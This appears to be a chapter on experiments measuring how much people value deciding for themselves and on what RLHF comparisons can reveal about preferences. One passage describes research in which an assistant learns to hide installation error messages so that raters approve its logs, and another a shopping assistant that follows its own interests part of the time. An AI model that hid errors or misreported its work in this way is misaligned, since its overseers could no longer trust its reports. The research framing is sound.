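The first part pairs a principal, who starts with the decision right, with an agent. Each chooses one of two projects, P or A, and an effort between 0 and 100, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds. Only the choices of whoever ends up with the decision right take effect, and only that person pays for the effort. In the first of ten games, an effort of *E* costs 0.01*E*² points, and the payoffs before this cost are as follows.

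| | Principal | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Project P succeeds | 220 | 190 |
| Project A succeeds | 190 | 220 |
| The project fails | 100 | 100 |

The principal also states the lowest effort at which she would let the agent decide. If the agent has chosen at least that much effort, he gets to decide, and otherwise she does. Neither sees the other's choice beforehand. The rule works like a secret reserve price in an auction. If she sets her minimum too low, she may have to delegate to an agent whose effort leaves her worse off, and if she sets it too high, she may have to decide herself when she would have preferred to delegate. She therefore does best to state the effort at which she is indifferent between the two. This holds whatever effort she expects from the agent, so beliefs of the kind that produced the traveller's *c* no longer affect what she states.

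Suppose a principal is selfish and risk-neutral, and doesn't care who decides. If she keeps control, her optimal effort is 60, which costs 36 points and gives her an average of 0.6 × 220 + 0.4 × 100 − 36 = 136. If the agent chooses project A with an effort of *e*, she gets 100 + 0.9*e* on average. This equals 136 when *e* is 40, so she sets her minimum at 40.

A second principal is the same except that she values control at 18 points. Keeping the decision is worth 136 + 18 = 154 to her, so she sets her minimum at 60, the effort at which delegating is worth the same (100 + 0.9 × 60 = 154). If the agent chooses an effort of 50, the first principal delegates and earns 145 on average, while the second keeps the decision and earns 136.

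We could not infer the second principal's motive from her minimum alone, because someone who felt differently about risk, or who cared about the agent's payoff, might also set a minimum other than 40. The second part of the experiment deals with this problem.

### Pricing the same outcomes without the decision

After the games, the principals priced 20 lotteries, two from each game. Bartling and colleagues built the lotteries from each principal's choices without telling her. The control lottery has the chances and payoffs she would have faced if she had kept the decision. The delegation lottery has those she would have faced if an agent had chosen project A and exactly her minimum effort. For example, in game 1 she might have chosen project P, an effort of 50, which costs 25, and a minimum effort of 40.

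| | Chance of success | Her payoff from success | Her payoff from failure | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control lottery | 50% | 195 | 75 | 135 |
| Delegation lottery | 40% | 190 | 100 | 136 |

Each lottery also pays another participant what the agent would have received in the game. For each lottery, the principal states her certainty equivalent, the smallest sure payment she would take instead. The computer then draws an amount at random. She receives that amount if it is at least as high as the one she stated and plays the lottery otherwise, so she has no reason to misstate her certainty equivalent.

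In *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) give the example of a player who sets her minimum effort at 40, which shows that keeping the decision and giving it up at that effort are equally good to her. Each option gives her a lottery over payoffs, and if she doesn't care who decides, she should price the two lotteries the same. Suppose she instead prices the control lottery at 140 and the delegation lottery at 160. Since she was indifferent between the two options in the game, control itself must have been worth 20 points to her.

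If *V*c is what she gets from holding the decision and *V*d what she gets from having delegated it, and CE stands for the certainty equivalent, her minimum implies

CE(control) + *V*c = CE(delegation) + *V*d,

and therefore

*V*c − *V*d = CE(delegation) − CE(control).

Her attitude to risk and her feelings about the other person's payoff affect both her minimum and her prices, so they do not by themselves create a gap. The experiment identifies only the difference between *V*c and *V*d, so a gap of 20 points could mean that she enjoys deciding or that she dislikes having someone else decide for her.

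The 69 principals in Bartling and colleagues' study valued the delegation lotteries on average 16.7 per cent more than the control lotteries, and 83 per cent of them had a positive average gap. They valued control more in games with higher stakes and less in games with a stronger conflict of interest between principal and agent. The minimum effort already protects principals when the agent's interests differ from theirs, so a stronger conflict need not make them hold on to control more firmly. The effect of the stakes suggests that people don't value control at a fixed sum, so we could not assume that a traveller who would pay €30 to choose her own train ticket would pay the same to choose her own house.

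### Explanations without a preference for control

Bartling and colleagues considered several ways the gap might arise without any preference for control. Ferreira and colleagues later repeated the experiment in France and Japan and made similar checks on 274 principals.

| Rival explanation | What we should see if it is right | What Ferreira and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion: giving up a right feels like a loss | A larger gap among people who turn down bets with small possible losses | No relation |
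| Illusion of control: people think their luck improves when they act themselves | A larger gap among people who pay to stop a pair of rolling dice themselves | No relation |
| Preference reversal: people overprice lotteries with large prizes | Larger prizes in the delegation lotteries | True of 56% of pairs, while the control lottery had the larger prize in 44% |
| Reciprocity between principal and agent | A larger gap when the principal demands less effort | The gap grew by 3.5 percentage points for every 10 points of effort she demanded |
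| Corner choices: a minimum of 1 or 100 may not be her true point of indifference | Many such choices | 6% of minimums were 1 and 5% were 100 |

Preference reversal may have increased the gap slightly, because the delegation lottery had the larger prize somewhat more often. But it can hardly explain why 89 per cent of these principals valued the delegation lotteries more on average.

People may also have become more cautious between the two parts of the experiment. The control lottery in the example is riskier, with payoffs of 75 and 195 instead of 100 and 190, so greater caution would lower a principal's valuation of it more. Take the selfish principal who chose an effort of 60 and a minimum of 40 and didn't care who decided. Suppose she was risk-neutral in the game but later valued the lotteries as if her utility were the square root of her points. She would value the control lottery, which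 yields 184 or 64, at 128.6 points and the delegation lottery at 132.6, a 4-point gap caused entirely by her greater caution.

Ferreira and colleagues simulated a change of this kind and found that it could have produced a positive gap in almost every game. But it could have produced gaps as large as the ones they measured only if people were far more averse to risk than most participants in other experiments. The change may therefore explain part of the measured value, but probably not all of it.

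Some principals may also have misunderstood the rule for the minimum effort and asked for more than they would accept, as people often do when bargaining. If the same selfish principal asked for 60 when she would accept 40, she would appear to value control at 18 points. Ferreira and colleagues made participants answer questions about the instructions before starting, and those who did better on a reasoning test valued control about as much as the others. This is evidence against confusion as the main explanation, although a bargaining habit need not depend on reasoning ability.

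The design also assumes that principals expect agents to choose project A. In France, agents chose project P in 32 per cent of the games in which the two projects paid differently. A principal who expected this would have accepted a lower effort, and the experiment would then have understated how much she valued control.

### Independence, power and self-reliance

Even if the whole gap reflects a preference for control, people could want control for different reasons. In the delegation game, a principal may value the decision right because it lets her carry out her own plan, avoid being subject to the agent's decision and determine what the agent earns. Ferreira and colleagues call these motives self-reliance, independence and power, and separated them by changing who the agent was.

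One group of principals had a human agent. A second had a bot, a computer program that always chose project A and picked its effort at random, so these principals had no other person to be independent of or have power over. In a third group, the bot decided on behalf of a person who received the agent's payoffs but had no say. These principals could have power over someone, but no person could decide for them. The value of independence is therefore the difference between the first and third groups, and the value of power is the difference between the third and second. Any value that principals in the second group place on deciding for themselves is the value of self-reliance.

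| Value in points | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Human agent | 41.3 | 19.3 |
| Bot deciding for a passive person | 42.4 | 31.4 |
| Bot alone | 36.5 | 40.9 |
| *Independence* | −1.1 | −12.1 |
| *Power* | 5.9 | −9.5 |
| *Self-reliance* | 36.5 | 40.9 |

One hundred points were worth €2.50 in France, so self-reliance was worth about 90 cents there. Self-reliance was the only motive whose value clearly differed from zero. The negative values for independence and power in Japan were significant only at the 10 per cent level. Ferreira and colleagues had expected all three motives to matter and were surprised by the result.

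The estimates of independence and power are more secure than the estimate of self-reliance, because any error that affects all three groups equally cancels out when we subtract one group's result from another's. If people became more cautious when they priced the lotteries, the resulting gap would count entirely as self-reliance. Caring about how decision rights are shared between people could affect the result with a human agent, but not the result with a bot alone.

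Principals in the second group might also have kept control because they disliked leaving their payoff to a random device. To test this, Ferreira and colleagues ran further sessions in Rennes and Osaka in which the bot chose a known effort, either 50 or 60, with 95 per cent probability. If people disliked randomness, control should have been worth less when the bot was more predictable. The value of control fell by a few points at most in Osaka and tended to rise in Rennes, so dislike of randomness is unlikely to explain the result.

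The subtraction assumes that the motives add up and don't influence each other. People who can carry out their own plan may stop caring about independence, so it could appear to have no value here but might still matter elsewhere. Ferreira and colleagues suggest this may be why Claudia Neri and Hendrik Rommeswinkel reached a different conclusion. In Neri and Rommeswinkel's experiment, principals stated, before choosing between two options, what they would pay to have their own choice take effect. These principals cared about independence but not about power or freedom of choice.

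### Individuals and teams

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020) repeated the original experiment in Cologne with the same software and almost the same instructions. The 60 individual principals valued the delegation lotteries 17.0 per cent more than the control lotteries, compared with 16.7 per cent in the original. This agreement suggests that the first result was not due to chance, but both studies would share any bias in the method.

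Buffat and colleagues also had 30 pairs of people act as principals. The two members of a team could exchange messages and had to agree on every choice. On average, teams valued control at 17.6 per cent, almost the same as individuals did. After the experiment, each member reported whether she had felt excluded from the decisions and whether she had given up at some point. In 21 teams, neither member reported either, and these teams valued control at only 8.6 per cent. The other nine teams valued it at 38.7 per cent.

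Talking a decision through may make people care less about who makes it, but it may also help them avoid mistakes. If so, part of the 17 per cent among individuals is error. In teams with conflicts, one member may have had more influence over the minimum effort and the other over the prices. The gap would then combine two people's judgements rather than measure a preference that either of them had. Nine teams are too few to decide between these explanations. Buffat and colleagues also did not assign teams to have conflicts, so we cannot tell whether conflict made control more valuable or whether people who valued control more got into conflicts.

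### Paying to choose between equally good options

Principals in the delegation game have to choose projects, efforts and minimums, then price lotteries, and an error at any stage can affect the result. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) use a simpler method in *Choosing (not) to choose*. They first find two options that a person considers equally good, then ask what she would pay to choose between them herself.

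They recruited 1,422 people online. In the first step, each person chose ten times between two lotteries. Lottery A paid 600 points with a 25 per cent chance and 1,600 with a 75 per cent chance. Lottery B paid 600 points or a larger amount with equal chances. A computer adjusted the larger amount after each choice to find the value that made the person indifferent between the lotteries. For someone neutral towards risk, this value is 2,100, which gives both lotteries an average of 1,350 points.

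In the second step, the person could pay to choose between the two lotteries herself or let another participant choose for her for free. In some decisions the price was negative, so she was paid a bonus for choosing herself. The other participant earned a fixed payment, so power over someone else's earnings could not be a motive for choosing. If the two lotteries are equally good to her, the other participant's choice cannot make her better or worse off. Someone who cares only about outcomes should therefore delegate at any positive price and choose for herself at any negative one.

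| Value of choosing for oneself | Share of people | Average amount, as a share of the lottery's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 53.8% | 14% |
| Zero | 19.1% | 0% |
| Negative | 27.1% | 9%, paid to avoid choosing |

The average across everyone was 5.0 per cent. Giving an assistant this figure as a typical person's preference would be misleading, because more than a quarter of participants would have paid to have someone else choose.

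If the first step had missed a person's point of indifference, she might have paid to get the lottery she liked better. Freundt and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 49 per cent of participants whose choices in the first step were highly consistent. These people valued choosing at 5.6 per cent, while the estimated benefit from picking the better lottery was less than 1 per cent. When some participants later chose between their two lotteries, they picked each about half the time, as we would expect if they were indifferent.

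When participants could delegate to a coin toss instead of a person, the average value of deciding for oneself fell by half but stayed positive. By contrast, Ferreira and colleagues' bot hardly changed the value in France and raised it in Japan. The experiments used different tasks, so we cannot yet say in general whether people give up control more readily to a person or to a machine.

Freundt and colleagues acknowledge that their results could reflect a taste for or against randomness instead of a taste for or against choosing. Machina's mother, who preferred to toss a coin, might pay to delegate here because she wants a random result, although she doesn't mind making decisions. Someone with the opposite taste would pay to choose because she wants one lottery instead of a mixture of the two.

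The measured values were also unrelated to people's answers to standard psychological questionnaires about autonomy and control. These mostly measure how much control people feel they have, so we may learn little from them about how much someone would pay for more control.

### Delegating to artificial intelligence

In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) asked the same participants how willing they were to delegate to an AI and to a human in a hiring task and a forecasting task. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that the agents performed better, but were more willing to delegate to the AI. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that people's general wish to decide for themselves may explain their reluctance to use algorithms better than distrust of AI does.

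Their comparison is evidence against a special distrust of AI. It doesn't distinguish a wish to decide for oneself from a distrust of agents in general, because participants may have doubted that the agents' better record would hold for their own decisions. To measure *k*, an analyst would still need to know what participants expected to lose by delegating.

The same problem arises when people can choose how much to hand over. Zhu et al. (2026) found that 44 per cent of people preferred an AI that advised them and only 19 per cent preferred one that acted for them, although the AI that acted for them brought the highest gains. People who value control would choose the adviser, but so would people who want to check its suggestions for mistakes.

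*Controllable Complementarity* (2025) kept the AI's performance constant. In its second experiment, 116 people worked on a shared task with AI partners. They preferred partners whose behaviour they could control to partners whose settings were hidden, but they also judged the controllable partners to be more predictable and more effective. Their preference could therefore come from believing that these partners performed better.

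One could measure people's beliefs about an agent's accuracy directly. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), 296 participants chose between lotteries and made a decision about delegating to AI agents. They also earned money for correctly guessing how many of their own choices each agent would predict. If someone expects an agent to predict her choices almost perfectly but still won't let it choose for her, distrust of its accuracy probably doesn't explain her refusal.

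People may, however, adjust their beliefs to suit what they want to do. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports two experiments with 5,639 participants in total. Participants chose between a $5 donation for a mosquito net to protect one child and a $7 donation for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Some could delegate the choice to another participant and others to an AI, and those who delegated never learned the outcome. Participants delegated significantly more often when the delegate was an AI.

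In the second experiment, participants also rated the AI's ability to make moral decisions. They rated it more highly when they could delegate to it, especially if a real donation depended on the decision. Hüholt and Szech see this as evidence that people who want to avoid responsibility persuade themselves that the AI is capable. *k* is negative for such a person. An analyst who took that person's stated belief at face value would think they delegated because they trusted the AI, and would miss their wish to avoid the decision.

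Surveys can suggest which concerns to test. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked 289 American adults about handing everyday tasks and work to AI agents. People were more willing to automate a task if they trusted AI and expected it to save them time or money. Concern about privacy did not predict their answers once the analysis accounted for the other factors, but people were less willing if they feared automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling. That fear may be about losing the activity rather than the decision. Someone who loves cooking might be happy for an assistant to choose the recipe but not for a machine to cook the meal.

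The assistant's maker could adapt the method of Freundt and colleagues to test whether the traveller values choosing her own tickets. Suppose her choices show that she is indifferent between a €50 ticket without a table and a €60 ticket with one. The assistant offers to pick one for her without using private messages, or she can pay €2 to pick for herself. She can see both tickets in full. If she pays, neither the fare nor distrust of the assistant's judgement can explain why. She may want to make the choice herself, or she may dislike not knowing which ticket she will get. If she would still pay €2 after the assistant told her which ticket it would pick, uncertainty could not be the reason.

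## What comparisons used to train AI systems reveal

Companies that train AI systems seldom run experiments like these to find out what people value. They usually show people two outputs, such as two answers to the same question, and ask which is better. They use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a program that gives every output a score, and train the AI to produce outputs that score highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People can also give ratings, critiques or demonstrations, but most methods covered in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) take only pairwise comparisons as input.

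### From choices to values

The standard model of these choices is named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If *G*(A) is the total value of output A to the rater, she chooses A over B with probability

*P* = exp *G*(A) / (exp *G*(A) + exp *G*(B)).

This is the softmax rule for two options, and it rearranges to

log [*P*/(1 − *P*)] = *G*(A) − *G*(B).

If raters choose A over B 73 per cent of the time, A is worth one unit more, where the noise in their choices sets the unit. We can fix the value of one output at zero and work out all the others by comparing them with it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that comparisons therefore identify total value up to a constant, provided that raters see everything and share one set of values. Adding a constant to every output's value doesn't change which output is best, so the comparisons also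 determine what the AI should do.

Raters usually compare answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to the scores of all answers to one prompt would not change the choices those scores predict. Raters' choices can therefore show how much better one answer about tax is than another, but not whether people gain more from good answers about tax than from good answers about gardening.

How much comparisons reveal depends on the errors raters make. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that raters who never made errors would reveal only the order of the outputs. Suppose an AI can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing, where losing is worth −10. The gamble is better than the safe action if winning is worth 11, but worse if winning is worth 9.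 In both cases, an error-free rater comparing the outcomes would rank winning above the safe result and the safe result above losing, so the comparisons wouldn't show which action is better. A rater whose errors follow the Bradley-Terry model would pick the safe result over winning about twice in 100,000 comparisons if winning is worth 11, and about 12 times if it is worth 9. With unlimited data we could tell the two cases apart, but only by assuming that the model is exactly right about very rare errors.

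### Judging the result or the decision

Raters often see only an extract from a longer course of events. Most methods assume that raters add up the rewards within the extract and ignore what comes before and after. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe two short clips of a car. In one, the car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The scrape is the only damage in either clip, so a rater who adds up rewards should prefer the clip in which the car is about to crash.

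Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible. Without chance events, this is

regret = *V*(start) − [rewards in the extract + *V*(end)],

where *V* is the value of a situation if everything goes as well as possible from then on. The speeding car has high regret because its end point is so bad. When chance matters, regret depends on how good each action was on average, so buying a lottery ticket is equally unwise whether or not it wins.

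What comparisons can identify depends on which of these models is right. Suppose the consultant who chose between home and work compares two one-day extracts from her life. In one she goes from home to work, and in the other she stays at work.

| Her reward function | Prefers going to work, if she adds up rewards | Prefers going to work, if she judges by regret |
|---|---|---|
| For choosing work | 50% | 50% |
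| For changing place | Over 99.9% | 50% |
| For being at work | 25% | 50% |

If she adds up rewards, one comparison is enough to distinguish three reward functions that her daily behaviour could not distinguish. If she judges by regret, both days score zero under all three functions, because she did the best thing available on both days. Her comparisons then provide no more information about her rewards than her behaviour did.

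For choosing actions, however, regret is more informative. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons by regret identify the best policies even if raters never make errors. In the example above, a rater who judges by regret would prefer the gamble, whether it won or lost, exactly when it was the better choice.

If people compare extracts by their total reward, their choices can fail to identify the best policy, even with Bradley-Terry noise. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step it takes to reach a goal. Adding 2 points to every step leaves all comparisons between extracts of equal length the same, but the robot now does best by never reaching the goal. Comparing extracts of different lengths would reveal the change. Knox and colleagues also note that the best-known uses of RLHF in language models treated each comparison as covering a single step. Such comparisons contain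 no information about the discount factor, which determines how much weight the later parts of a conversation should get.

Knox and colleagues studied how people judge by teaching online workers a game in which a van makes deliveries, then asking them to compare short extracts from it. They kept 1,812 comparisons from 50 people who had understood the game. The regret model gave people's choices a geometric mean probability of about 57 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for the model that adds up rewards and 50 per cent for guessing. Neither model predicted individual choices well. When there were few comparisons to learn from, reward functions learned with the regret model also led to good driving more often than those learned with the other model.

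The game had no chance events, so the experiment could not test whether people forgive bad luck. The experiment shows that people consider what an extract leads to, but they might do this without judging the quality of decisions. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) assumes that raters add the value they expect to follow to the rewards they have seen. On this assumption, someone who expects the driver to brake in time may prefer the clip of the speeding car. *SP3O* (2026) also assumes that people extrapolate from what they see, but does not require them to know the best possible play.

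An analyst who chooses the wrong model can misread what people care about. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case in which raters judge by regret but the analyst assumes that they add up rewards. If the consultant enjoys being at work, this analyst would infer that she gets 0 for choosing work and −1 for choosing home. He would predict her behaviour correctly on ordinary days but incorrectly during the rail fault, when choosing work no longer guarantees that she gets there.

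### When raters see only part of what happened

Raters also may not know what the AI did. Lang and colleagues describe an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. The rater sees only a log. If she thinks a log without errors probably means a clean installation, she will approve, and the assistant learns to hide errors.

Lang and colleagues assume that she judges a log by the average value of the histories that could have produced it, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose a log reports success, and she believes there is an 80 per cent chance that the installation was clean and a 20 per cent chance that the assistant suppressed warnings. If we set the value of a visible failure at 0, her comparisons might show that this log is worth 4 to her. They then identify only

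0.8 *G*(clean) + 0.2 *G*(hidden) = 4.

A clean installation could be worth 5 and one with hidden warnings 0, or the clean one could be worth 0 and the other 20. In the second case, the assistant should suppress warnings every time. More comparisons between these logs would never distinguish the two explanations, even though we have assumed that the analyst knows her beliefs exactly.

Lang and colleagues define the remaining ambiguity as the set of changes to the values of histories that meet two conditions. The change must average to zero under every belief the rater forms from her observations, as here, where 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 20 = 0. It must also be the result of giving each state a reward and adding up the rewards along each history. If only the zero change meets both conditions, the comparisons identify total value up to a constant, as they do with full observation.

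The ambiguity can disappear if the rater's beliefs vary enough. Suppose some logs also record a suspiciously quick installation, which lowers her estimate of the chance of a clean installation to 50 per cent. Such a log is worth 2.5 to her under the first pair of values and 10 under the second, so her comparisons can now reveal which pair she holds.

The ambiguity can also vanish because the value of a history must equal the sum of the rewards for its states. In another example from Lang and colleagues, an empty log may mean that the assistant installed a package successfully or that it skipped the installation. The rater cannot tell which, but her comparisons still identify the value of each history, because no set of rewards for individual states could produce the only change in values that her beliefs would hide.

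Ordinary RLHF treats the rater's impression as the true value. Lang and colleagues proved that if none of the truly best policies looks best to the rater, the policy RLHF favours must have at least one of two faults. It leads the rater to overestimate its results by more, on average, than a truly best policy would, or it sacrifices value to avoid being underrated, for instance by printing long logs that nobody wants to read.

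In four simulated settings, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that used the rater's true beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the values were still ambiguous. They also proved that when no ambiguity remains, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. But the bound on these errors grows as the beliefs get closer to ones that would leave the values ambiguous. It is also hard to specify the rater's beliefs for complex tasks, since people don't form an opinion about every detail of what a computer did.

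### When raters disagree

Even raters who see everything may have different preferences. Suppose 60 per cent of them prefer answer A by 3 units, 40 per cent prefer answer B by 6 units, and each chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model.

| Group | Share of raters | Value of A minus value of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | 60% | 3 | 95.3% |
| Prefers B | 40% | −6 | 0.2% |
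| All raters | 100% | −0.6 on average | 57.3% |

If 60 per cent of raters prefer A by 3 units on a log-odds scale and 40 per cent prefer B by 6, then B is better on average by 0.6 units (0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 6 = −0.6). But A wins about 57 per cent of the pooled comparisons, so a single Bradley-Terry model fitted to them would score A 0.29 units higher than B. The pooled data would be the same if every rater preferred A by 0.29 units.

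The pooled choices contain little information about how strongly people feel. If the minority preferred B by 3 units instead of 6, the average would favour A by 0.6 units, yet A's share of choices would rise only from 57 to 59 per cent. The share changes so little because someone who prefers B by 3 units already chooses it almost every time, and a stronger preference can hardly make them choose it more often.

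Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the data, such as a rater's identity or the instructions she received. They proved that when every pair is equally likely to be compared, standard RLHF ranks outputs by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it wins against the others. In their example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which slightly benefits the majority and badly harms the students who need the money.

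The Borda count can even disagree with both the majority and the average utility across raters. Suppose 51 per cent of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another 48 per cent rank them B, C, A, and 1 per cent rank them C, B, A. A wins 51 per cent of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins 49 per cent of its comparisons with A and 99 per cent with C, an average of 74 per cent. RLHF would therefore rank B first, even if the 51 per cent preferred A so strongly that A also had the highest average utility. If raters had compared only A and B, RLHF would have ranked A first.

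The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every output, except for some unusual distributions. But Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from pooled comparisons, however many there are.

Researchers can detect some of the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single score. They used a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. In one version of the method, differences between answers explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on the helpfulness comparisons, and 77 per cent when it was trained only on the harmlessness comparisons. The figure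 fell to 53 per cent when the model was trained on both sets, even though it received no information about the raters' differing instructions.

A cautious system can use this information by judging each answer by the low end of its distribution. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25 per cent of the time, and another version of their method reduced this to 13 per cent. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. The method identifies where raters disagree and can make a system safer, but it can't guarantee the correct average.

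Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, try to recover the ranking of options by average utility. They show that, under certain conditions, standard fitting gives less weight to people with stronger preferences, whose choices are more certain. They instead fit utilities that agree with as many choices as possible, regardless of how large the majorities are. This method recovers the correct ranking if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, because the majority then always prefers the option with the higher average.

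The sign estimator was tested on 200 people simulated by a language model from real survey responses. The utilities assign weights to features of the answers, so the error can be measured as the angle between the estimated and true average weights. The sign estimator reduced this angle from 63 to 41 degrees and the share of comparisons ranked wrongly from about 12 to 8 per cent. The simulated people did not satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, so the method can help even when the assumption does not hold exactly. It would still fail in the example with 60 and 40 per cent, where the majority prefers A but the average favours B.

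Averaging raters' preferences also requires a common unit. The example assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy, but a rater who seems to prefer B by 6 units may just choose more consistently than the others. If the minority's choices are half as noisy, their preference for B is only 3 units on the majority's scale, and A is better on average. Keeping a separate record for each rater would not settle this, because a rater's choices don't separately identify how strong her preferences are and how noisy her choices are. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats as open questions which average or other summary of raters' preferences a system should aim for, and when comparisons can identify it.

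Raters' answers may also be poor evidence of their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that, in its model of RLHF with anonymous raters, nearly every rater gains by exaggerating how strongly she feels, and there is no point at which she should stop. Other raters may have no settled view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) uses raters' inconsistency as a warning sign of this and reports that inconsistency varies between subjects.

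### Concerns that the comparisons leave out

Suppose now that raters see everything, agree with each other and answer honestly. Their choices can still reveal only concerns that favour one output over the other. In the simplest case, a rater's utility is a weighted sum of the five arguments used so far:

*U* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*ᵣ*r* + *w*ₕ*h* + *w*_d*d*.

When she compares two outputs, any argument with the same value for both cancels. In a typical comparison of chatbot answers, four of the five arguments cancel. She earns the same fee whichever answer she picks, the same AI wrote both answers in the same way, nobody gains or loses the right to decide anything, and her own act is always to pick one of two answers. Only the answers' usefulness to the person who will read them differs. Her choices are therefore consistent with any values of *w*₁, *w*ᵣ, *w*ₕ and *w*_d, much as Carla's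 fruit purchases were consistent with any concern for David.

The comparisons don't reveal how much she cares about the reader either. If she picks the more useful answer, she presumably wishes the reader well, but she might not give up a cent to help. To learn about each concern, the company would have to vary what it usually keeps the same.

| Concern | What usually stays the same | A comparison that would vary it |
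|---|---|---|
| Personal sacrifice | The rater's fee | The answer that is better for the reader costs the rater part of her bonus |
| Procedure | How the AI produced the output | The assistant finds the same ticket with or without reading the traveller's messages |
| Deciding for oneself | Who makes the decision | The traveller gets the same ticket, chosen by her or by the assistant |
| Duty | The rater's own act | The same result follows whether the rater keeps a promise or breaks it |

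Comparisons of AI agents contain some variation in how the agents reach a result. One agent may ask for permission before it deletes a file, while another deletes it without asking. But the agent that asks may also be slower and less likely to delete the wrong file, so a rater who prefers it may care only about results. To tell whether raters value being asked, we would need pairs in which both agents deleted the same file, took equally long and had the same risk of deleting the wrong one.

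It also matters whose files they are. A rater who thinks agents should ask other people for permission has given an opinion about how to treat those people, which doesn't show what she would give up to keep control of her own files. A company could ask her to compare agents that work on her own computer, and make her bear the delay. Her answer would also need a reasonable chance of affecting what happens, since people may be more generous when their choices rarely count.

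A reward model trained without this variation will still score an agent that asks for permission. The score will depend on how the model generalises from other comparisons, so two models that fit the raters' choices equally well could score the agent very differently.

### When an AI has made some of the choices

The choices an AI makes for someone may also be evidence of her preferences. If the traveller lets an assistant buy her tickets, the purchases may reflect her preferences, the assistant's, or both. For instance, the assistant might favour tickets that earn its maker a commission.

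Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, models the mixture with two Luce rules. Under a Luce rule, named after the psychologist Duncan Luce, the chance of choosing an option is its utility divided by the total utility of everything on the menu. Bradley-Terry is the case with two options, if we take exp *G* as the utility. The assistant follows the person's utility *u* with probability α, which Suleymanov calls compliance, and its own utility *v* otherwise. It therefore chooses option *x* from a menu with probability

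α · *u*(*x*)/Σ*u*(*y*) + (1 − α) · *v*(*x*)/Σ*v*(*y*),

where the sums run over all the options *y* on the menu.

Under a single Luce rule, the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options stays the same when other options are added to the menu. Under a mixture of two different rules, the ratio generally changes, which makes it possible to separate them. The numbers in the table come from Suleymanov's example, with three trains as the options.

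| | Traveller | Assistant, as observed | Assistant's own rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early train, from all three | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Midday train, from all three | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Late train, from all three | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Early train, if there is no late train | 3/5 | 7/15 | 1/3 |
| Midday train, if there is no late train | 2/5 | 8/15 | 2/3 |

The traveller prefers the early train to the midday train by 3 to 2 on both menus. The assistant picks these two trains equally often from the full menu but favours the midday train by 8 to 7 when there is no late train, so it can't be following a single Luce rule.

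To find α, we subtract the traveller's share from the assistant's choices and require what remains to follow a Luce rule. The ratio of early to midday must then be the same on both menus:

(1/3 − α/2) / (1/3 − α/3) = (7/15 − 3α/5) / (8/15 − 2α/5).

Multiplying out gives 2α/45 = 1/45, so α = 1/2, and the last column of the table follows. The assistant's own utilities for the three trains are in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3, while the traveller's are 3 to 2 to 1. The assistant therefore ranks the trains in the opposite order to the traveller, but follows her preferences half the time.

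This calculation requires the same two options to appear on menus of different sizes, so comparisons of pairs alone are not enough. It also fails if the assistant always chooses with the same probabilities as the traveller, because the assistant could then either share her preferences or have different ones and comply perfectly. The difference matters if the assistant ever becomes less compliant, because an assistant that shares her preferences would still choose well for her.

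Suleymanov shows that the assistant's choices alone are almost always enough to recover both sets of utilities, provided that the menus are drawn from at least four options and the choices break the Luce pattern. But we cannot tell which set belongs to whom. An assistant that follows the traveller three quarters of the time produces the same record as one that follows her a quarter of the time, if their utilities are swapped. To tell which is which, we would need some of the traveller's own choices or a reason to believe that the assistant usually complies.

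Both sets of preferences might belong to the same person. A traveller who likes early trains on working days and late trains at weekends also follows a mixture of two rules. If a perfectly obedient assistant copied her choices and the records left out the day of the week, an analyst using only those records could mistake her weekend preferences for the assistant's own.

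## Choosing further data and knowing what it assumes

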